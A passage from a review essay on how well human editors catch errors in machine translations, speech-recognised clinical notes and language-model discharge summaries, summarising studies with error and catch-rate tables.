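The last row of the table bears more directly on whether human control helps. In French to English, which the machine translated well, the translations that departed furthest from its proposal tended to be worse, but in German, which it translated poorly, heavily edited translations tended to be better. Both patterns were highly significant. One would expect them if a good draft gives an editor few errors to remove and many correct words to spoil. These are only correlations, though, and translators may have edited most where a sentence was hard to translate anyway.

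Green and colleagues also used the translators' work to retrain the software. For German, retraining on the interactive sessions cut the edits that new drafts needed from 44.05 to 42.35 per 100 words, while retraining on corrected drafts cut them from 41.05 to 40.34. Most of the larger gain came from records of which suggestions translators had accepted, which a finished correction does not contain. Giving translators finer control can therefore slightly improve the drafts that later translators receive, even where it does not improve the current text.

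### What changed with neural translation

These experiments are dated because the 2014 system was statistical. It assembled sentences from fragments of earlier translations and often had trouble when a translator typed something it had not predicted. Neural networks handle this better. *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction* (Knowles and Koehn, 2016) compared a neural system with a statistical one that translated equally well without human input. The neural system predicted the translator's next word correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the statistical one, mainly because it recovered better after a wrong prediction.

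Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014) had already found signs that the time penalty was avoidable. In *Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing in practice*, a trial with nine professionals, translators with little training could be as fast with interactive suggestions as when correcting drafts, and they pressed fewer keys.

The first user study of a neural interactive system, by Knowles, Sánchez Torrón and Koehn, followed in 2019. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reports that eight professionals used the system to translate news from English into Spanish. Interactive suggestion did better on most measures, but fluency problems were more than twice as frequent as in corrected drafts. The researchers thought this was partly because their editing program had no automatic grammar correction. That seems likely, because people who type more make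 more typing errors, and editors who accept a fluent draft make hardly any. Most of the translators liked the system, though one rejected it on every question. A couple worried that translators would lose their voice, or become overconfident because the tool was so quick and pleasant.

Briva-Iglesias had 11 professionals translate from English into Spanish for two weeks, using a neural system from the company Lilt in both modes. This time the interactive mode was significantly faster and produced more fluent translations. The translators also preferred it because they felt more in control. Spence Green, who led the earlier Stanford experiments, co-founded Lilt, so the study partly tested a commercial successor to the 2014 program.

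Adequacy, or how well a translation keeps the content of the source, matters more for patient safety, and Briva-Iglesias found no difference in it between the modes. With 11 translators, the study could have missed a small difference, but the translators' feeling of control clearly rose more than any measured protection against errors of meaning.

None of these comparisons planted errors in the machine's proposals to test which mode exposed them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did plant errors, but only in drafts for correction. The researchers used an open neural model to translate biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch, then added 13 critical errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Twenty-four professionals corrected the texts, some working from plain drafts and others from drafts with likely errors highlighted.

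The highlights came from two kinds of software or from the edits of three other translators, and each source marked most of the planted errors. The translators' highlights marked words that at least two of the three had changed. This suggests that professionals who can read both languages probably notice most errors as blatant as a reversed statement, although it is less precise evidence than a catch rate for the 24 people in the main experiment.

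Highlighting is another way to give an editor finer control, but no kind of highlighting consistently made translators faster. On the biomedical texts, two thirds of those who worked with highlights were slower than they were without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights.

The experiments give little reason to think that translators catch more errors of meaning when they take suggestions step by step than when they correct a finished draft. Working with suggestions took about a fifth longer in 2014, but the difference seems to have disappeared with better software and more practice. As far as anyone has measured, translators who prefer suggestions can use them without making the text less accurate. For a hospital that wants fewer dangerous mistakes in its translations, the evidence for employing someone who knows both languages is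 stronger than the evidence for choosing one editing mode over the other.

### Discharge instructions

Patients leaving an emergency department get written instructions on which medicines to take and when to come back, so a translation error can lead directly to a wrong dose or a missed warning sign. These instructions are also hard to translate because they mix standard paragraphs with text that clinicians enter in a hurry, including misspellings and dictation errors.

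*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of fully automated translation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, on 100 sets of instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rated the unedited translations from 1 to 5, where 3 or lower meant unfit for clinical use. The average ratings were 5.0 for completeness, 4.9 for meaning and 4.8 for fluency.

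Only one translation received a 3. A reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team later decided that the term was acceptable because it is one of several used in Spanish. If that reviewer had been editing the text, she might well have changed it to *concusión* without correcting any error.

With no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would affect many patients in a busy department. The ratings also depend on the reviewers noticing errors. Four bilingual readers are a good safeguard, but planting a few errors, as Sarti and colleagues did, would have shown how many they caught. The team had also refined its instructions to the model on samples from the same hospital, and it tested only Spanish, for which translation software has far more training text than for most languages.

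The study did not compare the model's translations with professional translations or with model drafts that a professional had corrected. Carreras Tartak and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 paediatric texts in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did about as well as interpreters. Twenty texts can reveal frequent failures but are far too few to compare rare and serious errors. If one instruction in 100 contained a dangerous mistake and a professional's corrections removed half of those mistakes, a study would need well over a thousand instructions to detect the improvement reliably, even if it compared every corrected text with its own draft.

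It is uncertain whether professional correction still makes Spanish discharge instructions safer. The case for correction is stronger where machine translation is weaker, as it was for German in 2014.

### When the clinician cannot read the translation

All the translators in these experiments knew both languages, but an emergency physician who needs instructions in Vietnamese often can't read Vietnamese. She can check the English text, but she can't judge the software's translation of it. If she approves the translation anyway, her review catches none of its errors, and the process is effectively full automation even though the hospital nominally has a reviewer.

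In their review of earlier work, Green and colleagues mention two studies in which editors who knew only the language of the translation improved machine translations, although they did not match bilingual translators and were usually slower. Those editors could at least repair a sentence that made no sense, whereas the physician knows only the language of the source.

Words she recognises may even mislead her. If the software leaves "once" untranslated in "take once a day", the word will look right to her, but *once* means eleven in Spanish.

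One remedy is back-translation, in which software translates the text back into English so that she can compare it with what she wrote. But the second translation can add errors of its own or hide those in the first. If a Spanish sentence contains a stray "once", for example, the software might well turn it back into "once a day". Highlighting doubtful words would show her where an error might be but not what is wrong, so she would still need an interpreter to resolve the doubt.

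A hospital could send every translation to an interpreter before the patient leaves, which would restore real review of the draft. In practice, the alternative to an unchecked machine translation is often worse. Carreras Tartak and colleagues write that most patients who prefer another language still receive their instructions in English, and that clinicians who try to translate them often use tools such as Google Translate without their hospital's approval. For a patient who cannot read English, a translation with a 3% risk of a serious error may be safer than accurate instructions in English.

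## Dictated clinical notes corrected by transcriptionists and physicians

Many US hospitals have relied on transcriptionists to correct machine-written drafts of dictated notes. The physician dictates into a telephone, speech recognition software turns the recording into text, a transcriptionist corrects it, and the physician reads the result and signs. This is draft and review with two successive reviewers, although the software only transcribes speech. The transcriptionist can check the text against the recording, unlike a physician approving instructions in a language she can't read.

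*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 dictated notes through every stage. The notes came from 144 physicians in two health systems, in Boston and Colorado, who dictated them in 2016 using the same Nuance software. They were discharge summaries, office notes and reports of operations, and the recordings averaged about 500 words.

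For each note, a pharmacy or medical student replayed the recording at different speeds and wrote out what the physician had said. Annotators compared this transcript with the software's text, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. Two physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. The researchers could see from the software's unedited text what full automation would have produced from the same dictations.

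### What each check removed

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, or by 91%, and physicians then cut it to 21, or by a further 49%. Human control was far better than full automation here. The corrected notes may even have had slightly fewer errors than typed notes, in which the same team had earlier found 0.45 errors per 100 words, but those were different notes.

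The two percentages are net figures, based on the errors people removed minus the errors they introduced. One transcriptionist, for example, typed "we counseled hom". If physicians introduced five of the 21 errors in the signed notes, they removed 25 of the 41 errors in the transcriptionists' versions, a catch rate of 61% instead of 49%. The true catch rates are therefore at least as high as the net figures.

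Physicians may have removed some of those errors without noticing them. They deleted information from 37 notes, and any errors in that text were deleted with it. They also added information to 59 notes. Errors in those additions could have been missed in the count, because a recording can't be used to check whether something the physician never dictated is true.

The study probably missed other errors. The students consulted the transcriptionist's version while writing their transcripts, so a word that both misheard in the same way would have counted as correct. In a subset of 33 notes, each annotator also missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of these were minor.

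The physicians' check cut medication errors of all kinds from 15 to 6, but diagnosis errors only fell from 21 to 18, and errors in the physical examination stayed at 15. Perhaps physicians read the drug names most carefully, but with numbers this small the pattern could be chance.

### Why the transcriptionists caught so much

Many of the software's errors were obvious even without the recording. It turned "initiated on lamotrigine therapy" (lamotrigine is an epilepsy drug) into "initiated on layman will try therapy", and wrote that a man driving a Camry was "driving an Academy".

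Other errors leave sentences that read normally. The software replaced Rapamune, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, with verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose. "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" became "The patient did agree with this recommendation". The software also reduced a list of four allergies to one, yellow dye. Someone listening to the recording can catch all of these errors, but a reader without it would have to know the patient to notice them.

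One physician dictated 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN for pain" (PRN means "as needed"). The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. "Every four hours for pain" is a complete instruction, so a reader could not tell from the note that anything was missing. Anyone who followed it literally would give six doses a day whether or not the patient was in pain.

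The transcriptionists had nearly ideal conditions for reviewing. The software made about 38 errors per note, so they had good reason to distrust it and constant practice in finding mistakes. They also had the recording, and correcting the text was their job, whereas physicians had to fit it in among other work.

By the time a note reached the physician, it contained about two errors, and only one note in seven had a clinically significant one. The median delay before signing was 23 hours, long enough for physicians to forget some of what they had dictated. The transcriptionists had already removed the easiest errors, so the difference between 91% and 49% doesn't show that physicians are worse at checking. The study did not vary the working conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

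But some physicians clearly did not read the notes closely. Transcriptionists who can't make out a word leave a mark such as "??__??" for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass".

### When the physician is the only reviewer

*NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019), written at the end of the same project, reports that by 2019 both health systems had moved mainly to dictation that physicians correct themselves on the screen. They had largely given up the transcriptionists' review, which had removed 91% of the clinically significant errors.

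Zhou's team filmed ten physicians as they dictated and corrected notes on fictional patients. The recordings showed what happened to each error, so they give an actual catch rate rather than a net figure. The software made 63 errors, and the physicians corrected 37, or 59%. They caught all eight errors in medical terms such as diagnoses, procedures or drug names. The 26 they missed were all in non-medical words and punctuation, but this group included negations, and a lost "no" can reverse a finding.

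The physicians may have missed these words partly because they were looking for other kinds of errors. Eight of the ten named proper names as a common type of error and six named drugs, but the largest group of errors on the recordings was pronouns, articles and other short words. The physicians also knew they were being filmed, so they may have checked more carefully than usual.

The same physicians left 57 errors in notes they typed and 30 in notes they dictated. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it doesn't suggest that dictation made their notes worse.

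Two Australian trials found the opposite. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, had 35 emergency physicians in Sydney complete standard tasks in an electronic record, half by keyboard and mouse and half with Nuance's Dragon software. The study repeated a 2015 trial after the researchers had tried to fix the technical problems that might have put speech recognition at a disadvantage.

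| | Keyboard, 2015 | Speech, 2015 | Keyboard, 2016 | Speech, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors other than typing slips | 32 | 138 | 26 | 137 |
| Errors with potential for major harm | 13 | 50 | 9 | 43 |

Complex tasks also took 17% longer with speech recognition in 2016. The physicians could correct the text in both conditions, but this did not prevent the extra errors. On these tasks, accuracy was a reason not to use the software at all. The trials did not count the software's errors before correction, so we can't calculate what share of them the physicians caught.

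The trials by Hodgson and colleagues conflict less with Zhou's simulation than they seem to. The researchers counted typing slips separately, and in 2016 participants made more of them with the keyboard (86) than with speech (64). Participants also had to navigate the record and fill in its fields, where a failed voice command can put text in the wrong place. The researchers attributed 98 of the speech errors in 2016 at least partly to the software or its connection with the record system. The trials are therefore better evidence about operating a medical record by voice than about dictating a letter.

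Records from ordinary practice suggest that errors often remained after the physician's check. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review by Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), cites a study of emergency department notes that found at least one error in 71% of them and a critical error in 15%. A manager at a speech recognition company pointed out in *For The Record* (2017) that those notes dated from 2012.

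Known cases of harm are rare. *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks* cites an analysis of 51,000 closed malpractice claims, nine of which involved harm from wrongly transcribed dictation. But a claim requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to the note, so the number of claims is a poor guide to how often such harm occurs.

How much physicians edit doesn't show how well they check, either. *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (2018) analysed 649 notes that nine physicians dictated on hospital rounds and edited later. They added 40% of the words in the final notes while editing, but most of this was new material, such as test results and treatment plans, and some of it came from the previous day's note. Short corrections that affected accuracy amounted to less than 3% of the dictated words. One physician dictated whole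 notes and changed very little. The researchers had not kept the recordings, so they could not count the errors the physicians had missed.

### How accurate medical speech recognition is now

All these hospital results come from speech recognition of 2019 or earlier. Current tests usually report a word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

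Zhou and colleagues could count several wrong words in a row as one error, so their rate of 7.4 errors per 100 words would probably be higher if each wrong word were counted separately.

*MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's small open model for medical dictation with two general models, using physicians' dictations from four specialties and a public test set.

| Word error rate | Physicians' dictation, by specialty | Public test set |
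|---|---|---|
| MedASR | 4.6–8.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 10.0–21.3% | 5.9% |
| Whisper Large-v3 (OpenAI) | 25.3–44.5% | 12.5% |

MedASR had an advantage on the specialty recordings because Google had trained it on other recordings from the same collection, though with different speakers. Gemini was almost as accurate as MedASR on the public set.

Results also vary widely with the kind of speech. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, tested MedASR in a simpler configuration and measured a word error rate of 17.9% on accented English and 42.8% on mock consultations. Conversation need not be that hard for software. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) reports 3.0% for the best system on German conversations about patients' medical histories. (Software that composes a note from such a conversation can make further errors in the writing.)

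A transcript can be 95% correct and still have the wrong drug name, so Behling calculated a separate error rate for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. On the accented speech, a small version of Whisper got 23.0% of all words wrong but 30.8% of the listed terms.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, had narrators read 200 records aloud and gave the recordings to ten systems. Dragon Medical One, which both of Zhou's health systems had adopted, had a median word error rate of 24.1% without adaptation to the speaker or specialty. The most accurate system, at 3.7%, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe the recording and then again to correct the transcript. The correction step does the transcriptionist's job, but uses only the text and can't replay the recording.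 It cut the error rate for clinical terms from 7.7% to 3.5%.

In quiet conditions, 2% of this system's transcripts contained an error that changed the clinical meaning without being obvious, compared with 7.8% of Zhou's notes that still had a clinically significant error after two people had checked them. The comparison favors the new system because the orthodontic records were less than half as long, the narrators read from a script, and O'Kane and colleagues left out errors that a reader would easily spot. Even so, the best unedited transcripts now seem to have error rates in the same range as the reviewed notes of 2016.

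A reviewer can do little to improve 200 records that contain only four such errors. If she catches two, she must introduce fewer than two of her own across all 200 records to make the set safer. With Dragon Medical One and background noise, 66% of the transcripts contained such an error, so a transcriptionist would still have many to correct.

Atiku and colleagues conclude from 32 studies that using speech recognition without supervision is unsafe. This is true of many of the systems they cover, but the studies date back as far as 2008, and they do not establish whether a person still improves the output of the best current systems. Atiku and colleagues also at one point mistake the share of emergency notes with errors, 71%, for a word error rate.

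O'Kane and colleagues did not have clinicians correct the transcripts, so their study doesn't answer this either, but it gives a reason to expect a lower catch rate than in 2016. Some systems wrote "broccoli" for "buccally" (towards the cheek), which any dentist would notice. But "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine" looks normal, and a dentist needs the recording, an X-ray or the patient's mouth to catch it. The researchers found such errors hard to spot even when searching for them, and they warn that a transcript with near-perfect grammar may encourage automation bias.

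## Discharge summaries drafted by a model and edited by physicians

A language model that drafts a discharge summary selects what goes into it, whereas speech recognition software only transcribes what the physician said. The next doctor uses the summary to learn why the patient came to the hospital, what the staff found and did, and what should happen now. The patient's record can run to dozens of notes, and the summary must leave out most of what is in them. An omission is therefore an error only if the missing fact mattered, and careful physicians can disagree about that.

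EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* describes a drafting tool that went live at a London hospital trust in 2026. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians worked for ten weeks with drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they used the model's text in 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details were the main concern.

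### Errors in the unedited drafts

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined such drafts before anyone edited them. They had two OpenAI models from 2023 summarise the physician's note from each of 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. The median length was about 800 words for the notes and 235 for GPT-4's summaries. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note.

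| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong detail | 10% | 36% |
| An unsupported addition | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error | 33% | 10% |

The better model made far fewer wrong statements but left out relevant facts almost as often.

GPT-4's unsupported additions look worse here than they would in a hospital. The university removes identifying details from records it gives researchers, and this process had evidently removed some clinical words too. GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses, despite instructions to add nothing. These guesses account for 15 of the 48 unsupported additions that the researchers classified, including the most dangerous one, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Another 11 were follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, which could easily occur even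 with a complete record.

An emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 to 7. The average was only 0.57, but it was higher for wrong details (0.70) and omissions (0.67) than for unsupported additions (0.42). Two of the three errors that could have led to permanent harm were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye. The ranking is tentative because one person did all the scoring and there were few serious errors. If the ranking is right, an editor who removes only the unsupported additions leaves most of the potential harm in the summaries.

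The omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries had one. Editors may not check that section closely. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found fewer edits in the physical examination and test results than in the narrative parts of visit notes, though those sections may also have needed less correction.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study in a Dutch hospital, found that 6.8% of unedited drafts got low scores for completeness, because of omissions rather than fabrications. The researchers excluded edited drafts so that physicians' differing preferences for detail and formatting would not obscure the model's own strengths and weaknesses. That is sensible for testing a model, but a test of human control also has to measure those preferences, because they determine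 what the editor cuts.

### Unedited drafts against doctors' own summaries

In November 2026, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. Practising physicians with access to the full electronic records reviewed 645 drafts by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 649 summaries that clinicians wrote at five London hospitals in 2022 and 2023. Yesil (2026) gives the main results in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

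| | GPT-4o mini | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm score of 3 or more, account of the hospital stay | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Potential harm score of 3 or more, plans and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The reviewers were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to say they would sign the machine's draft with minor edits or none. These figures are a far better guide than an earlier study of a drafting system at five hospitals in northwest London, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which had only nine test cases.

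These results are a strong argument against going back to unaided writing, at least for short stays (the median was three days). If half of clinicians' summaries could harm someone through what they request or fail to request, they are a poor standard for judging a machine. Yesil concludes that real use "still demands strict human oversight", which may well be true, and the 26% of drafts with a high harm score would give an editor plenty to correct. But nobody in the study edited a draft, so it doesn't show whether editors would correct those errors. A reviewer's willingness to sign a draft doesn't show this either.

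### Six physicians in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared edited drafts with unedited ones. Their software is a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it on medical text and then on 592 emergency cases from their hospital in Seoul. When emergency physicians treat a patient alone, the software drafts the note from the first record of the visit and the list of prescriptions. When they consult another specialty, it uses the consultation request instead of the prescriptions. Fixed rules then add standard advice for the patient.

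Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases, first unaided and later by editing the software's drafts. Three senior colleagues rated the notes from 1 to 5. They saw the physician's own note, the unedited draft and the edited draft side by side in random order, labelled only A, B and C.

| Average rating | Physician alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
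| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise, but also slightly less complete and less correct, and all three changes were statistically significant. The edited notes were still better than the ones the physicians had written alone. Some studies of diagnosis have similarly found that a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone.

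Editing made the note more useful when the emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, but when they had consulted a specialist, the unedited draft was the most useful of the three. One possible reason is that the consultation request is itself a doctor's summary of the case, so a draft based on it may have needed less editing.

Song and colleagues also searched the 50 drafts for errors and found seven. One was a made-up splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The other six errors were omissions. In 21 of 36 cases, the physicians had also left the missing item out of the notes they wrote unaided. The researchers took this to mean that the items were unimportant rather than critical to safety. It might also mean that busy physicians forget the same things that the model omits. In the other 15 cases, the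 physician had thought the item worth including. The researchers do not report how many of the six omissions the physicians corrected when editing.

### The hour between the sessions

The physicians always wrote their own notes first. After a one-hour break, they got the same cases in a new order, with the drafts on the screen. An hour is too short to forget 50 patients, so they edited the drafts with the benefit of having already read each record and decided what mattered. They had also had an hour's practice with the task. These advantages probably account for part of the edited notes' gain over the unaided ones, and for part of the fall in median time per note from 69.5 seconds to 32.0.

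In the comparison between edited and unedited drafts, the bias instead favors the edited ones, because an editor who remembers the case should find more of the draft's errors than one who is new to it. Correctness still fell after editing. Tiredness may have hurt the editors' performance, since each had already written 50 notes. But the setting wasn't unfair in general, because physicians usually remember the real patients they discharge too.

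If half the physicians had started with the drafts, the researchers could have separated the effect of the software from the effect of seeing a case twice. They could have avoided the problem altogether by giving each physician the draft for only half of the cases.

### What a difference of 0.07 can show

The drop in correctness from 4.45 to 4.38 is equivalent to seven of every 100 ratings being one point lower. The raters agreed poorly about correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This makes it unclear what a point on the scale means, although disagreement doesn't by itself create a difference between two sets of notes.

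A more serious problem is that the raters saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each physician's versions. Repeated text is easy to recognise, and a rater who recognises it is no longer blind. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each rater's first viewing of each case. Edited drafts were still more concise than unedited ones, but they did not differ significantly in completeness or correctness.

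This weakens the finding but doesn't refute it, because the smaller analysis had a sixth as many cases per rater and could easily miss a difference of 0.07. Repetition may also have made the raters better at finding errors, in which case the later ratings are more accurate. Edited notes averaged 4.75 for correctness on first viewing and 4.38 across all viewings, so the raters' standards shifted by about five times the difference between the edited and unedited drafts.

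Rare errors also barely affect an average. Suppose that removing the invented splint raised the correctness rating of each of the five notes by two points. The average over 300 edited notes would rise by only 0.03, and a few clumsy cuts elsewhere would cancel that out. But a record of treatment that never took place could mislead the next doctor, unlike a slightly less polished sentence. Song and colleagues searched the drafts for errors but not the edited notes, so they have no list of introduced errors to compare with the five corrections. The ratings are good evidence that editing did not make the notes noticeably more correct, but weak evidence that it made them less correct.

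Five of the six physicians produced edited notes that were closer in wording to the software's drafts than to their own unaided notes. The sixth changed the drafts so much that the edited notes resembled the unaided notes about as closely as the drafts. Editing this heavily can introduce errors into a good draft. The physician keeps some of the software's content, but has as many opportunities to make mistakes as if she had written the note herself.

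### A trial in Kyoto where editing helped

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, got the opposite result with a weaker drafting tool. They randomly assigned 21 eye doctors to edit machine drafts or write unaided, using six fictional patient records. Four withdrew before starting, leaving 17. The tool, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model chosen partly for its speed, picked out facts from the record and put them into fixed templates. Specialists gave each document an overall score from 0 to 10 without knowing its source.

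| Average score | Physician alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points, far more than any change in Seoul, even allowing for the longer scale. Here the edited drafts scored higher than text from either physicians or the model alone, although for discharge summaries the advantage over physicians could be chance (p = 0.12). The gain was largest for referral letters, where the drafts were worst. Editors seem to have worked harder on those letters, taking about 53 seconds longer than colleagues who wrote them from scratch, though this difference was not significant either.

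Only one specialist scored each case in the trial, and for three of the six cases that specialist had helped write the patient records. The overall score also depends on style and format, so part of the gain may have come from rewording stiff template text. The unedited drafts scored about as well as the physicians' own documents on potential harm.

Still, the two studies are consistent. In Seoul, the model had learned from hundreds of the hospital's own notes and its drafts were better than the physicians' work, so editors had little to correct and could easily make the drafts worse. In Kyoto, the drafts were worse than the physicians' work, and editing improved them. Similarly, among the 2014 translators, heavy editing was associated with better results only where the machine translation was poor.

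Few studies have measured both the time physicians take to edit a model's drafts and the quality of the edited text. Of the 16 earlier studies that Takayama and colleagues list, 14 tested only the machine's output, and the other two timed physicians who edited drafts but did not grade the edited text. Takayama and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had measured both, but Song and colleagues had done so a year earlier.

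### Three minutes per summary in New York

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested editors who did not know the patient and had very little time. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. For each of 100 patients hospitalized for four to eight days, the researchers had one version written by the patient's own physicians and one drafted by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inside the record system.

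Ten residents edited the summaries. For each patient, a resident read the record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing which one the model had written. The model's drafts averaged 282 words, which take more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed, so the resident had less than two minutes left to check and correct each one.

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs. Each pair went to two of them, for 200 ratings in all. They found the edited machine drafts more complete, and saw no significant difference in conciseness, in how well the story held together or in the total score. The result for inventions went against the machine:

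| Which edited version was freer of inventions? | Ratings out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The physicians' | 52 | 26.0% |
| The machine's | 19 | 9.5% |
| No difference | 129 | 64.5% |

In 43 of the 52 ratings that favored the physicians' version, the raters judged it only slightly better. They attributed many of the machine's faults to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, which fits how the tool worked. The models of 2023 could not process a whole record at once, so the tool summarized each note, combined the summaries by day, summarized the changes from one day to the next, and wrote the hospital course from those. At each step it could get the order of events wrong.

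Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that machine drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now. The study can't establish that, because nobody rated the unedited drafts. They may have contained many inventions, most of which the residents removed, or only a few, none of which they removed. Either would leave a few more inventions in the edited drafts than in the physicians' summaries. The study does show that three minutes of editing was not enough to reduce inventions in the machine's drafts to the level in the physicians' summaries.

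Excessive trust in machines is an unlikely explanation, since the residents did not know which texts came from a machine. Lack of time, fluent wording and unfamiliar patients are all more plausible. The physicians had treated the patients they wrote about, and a resident with ten minutes to read the record could hardly make up for that advantage.

Residents changed 31.5% of the machine's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. They also changed the meaning of the machine's text less, by 2.4% compared with 4.9%. To measure the change in meaning, the researchers had a language model turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measured how far apart the lists were before and after editing. This method can show that a resident rewrote the story, but it detects corrections poorly, because changing "no bleeding" to "bleeding" barely alters what a text is about.

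The residents removed an average of 396 characters from the model's drafts and added 197. The physicians in Seoul must have edited in a similar way, since their edited notes were more concise and less complete than the drafts. Cutting is the quickest way to improve a long draft. It removes some fabricated statements, including ones the editor hasn't noticed, but it can't restore a missing fact and sometimes removes one that the draft included.

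Even so, a hospital might reasonably prefer the edited machine drafts. They were more complete, and their extra inventions were mostly minor. If omissions are on average somewhat more harmful than inventions, as the scores in the study by Williams and colleagues suggest, patients could be better off with fewer omissions and more inventions. But that depends on which facts are omitted or invented, and nobody graded how harmful the errors left after editing were.

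### Inventions and abbreviations in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a trial posted on medRxiv in October 2026, comes closest to a true catch rate because the researchers followed the model's errors from the draft into the signed record. They randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Clinicians put together some children's documents from standard templates, and for the others they edited drafts written by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with machine drafts.

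| Error in the machine's drafts | Found in drafts | Corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both together | 44 | 24 | 55% |

If the 44 errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand times. They may not be independent, since a model can expand the same abbreviation wrongly in several summaries. The gap is still large, though, and differences in skill or time pressure can't explain it, because both rates come from the same clinicians working on the same drafts.

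Suppose a doctor examines a child's lungs and writes "chest NAD", meaning "no abnormality detected", but the software expands this to "chest: no acute distress". Both readings of NAD are common and sound reassuring, but the first means the examination was normal, while the second means only that the child was not struggling to breathe. The doctor may miss the error when she reads the draft because she remembers writing something about the chest. She would be more likely to notice a splint that nobody applied, because she would not remember writing about one.

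The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. An auditor who counted edits would have concluded that the clinicians read the drafts carefully, and 16 of the 22 wrong expansions would have stayed in the records unnoticed.

Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential. The trial is too small to rule out serious errors, however, because finding none among the 58 children with machine drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families in both groups understood the visit about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

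Editing left at least 20 of the 44 known errors in the final texts. It improved the drafts overall if the clinicians introduced fewer than 24 errors, which seems likely for short documents about children they had just seen. But Yesil gives no count of omissions or introduced errors.

### Which errors the editors noticed

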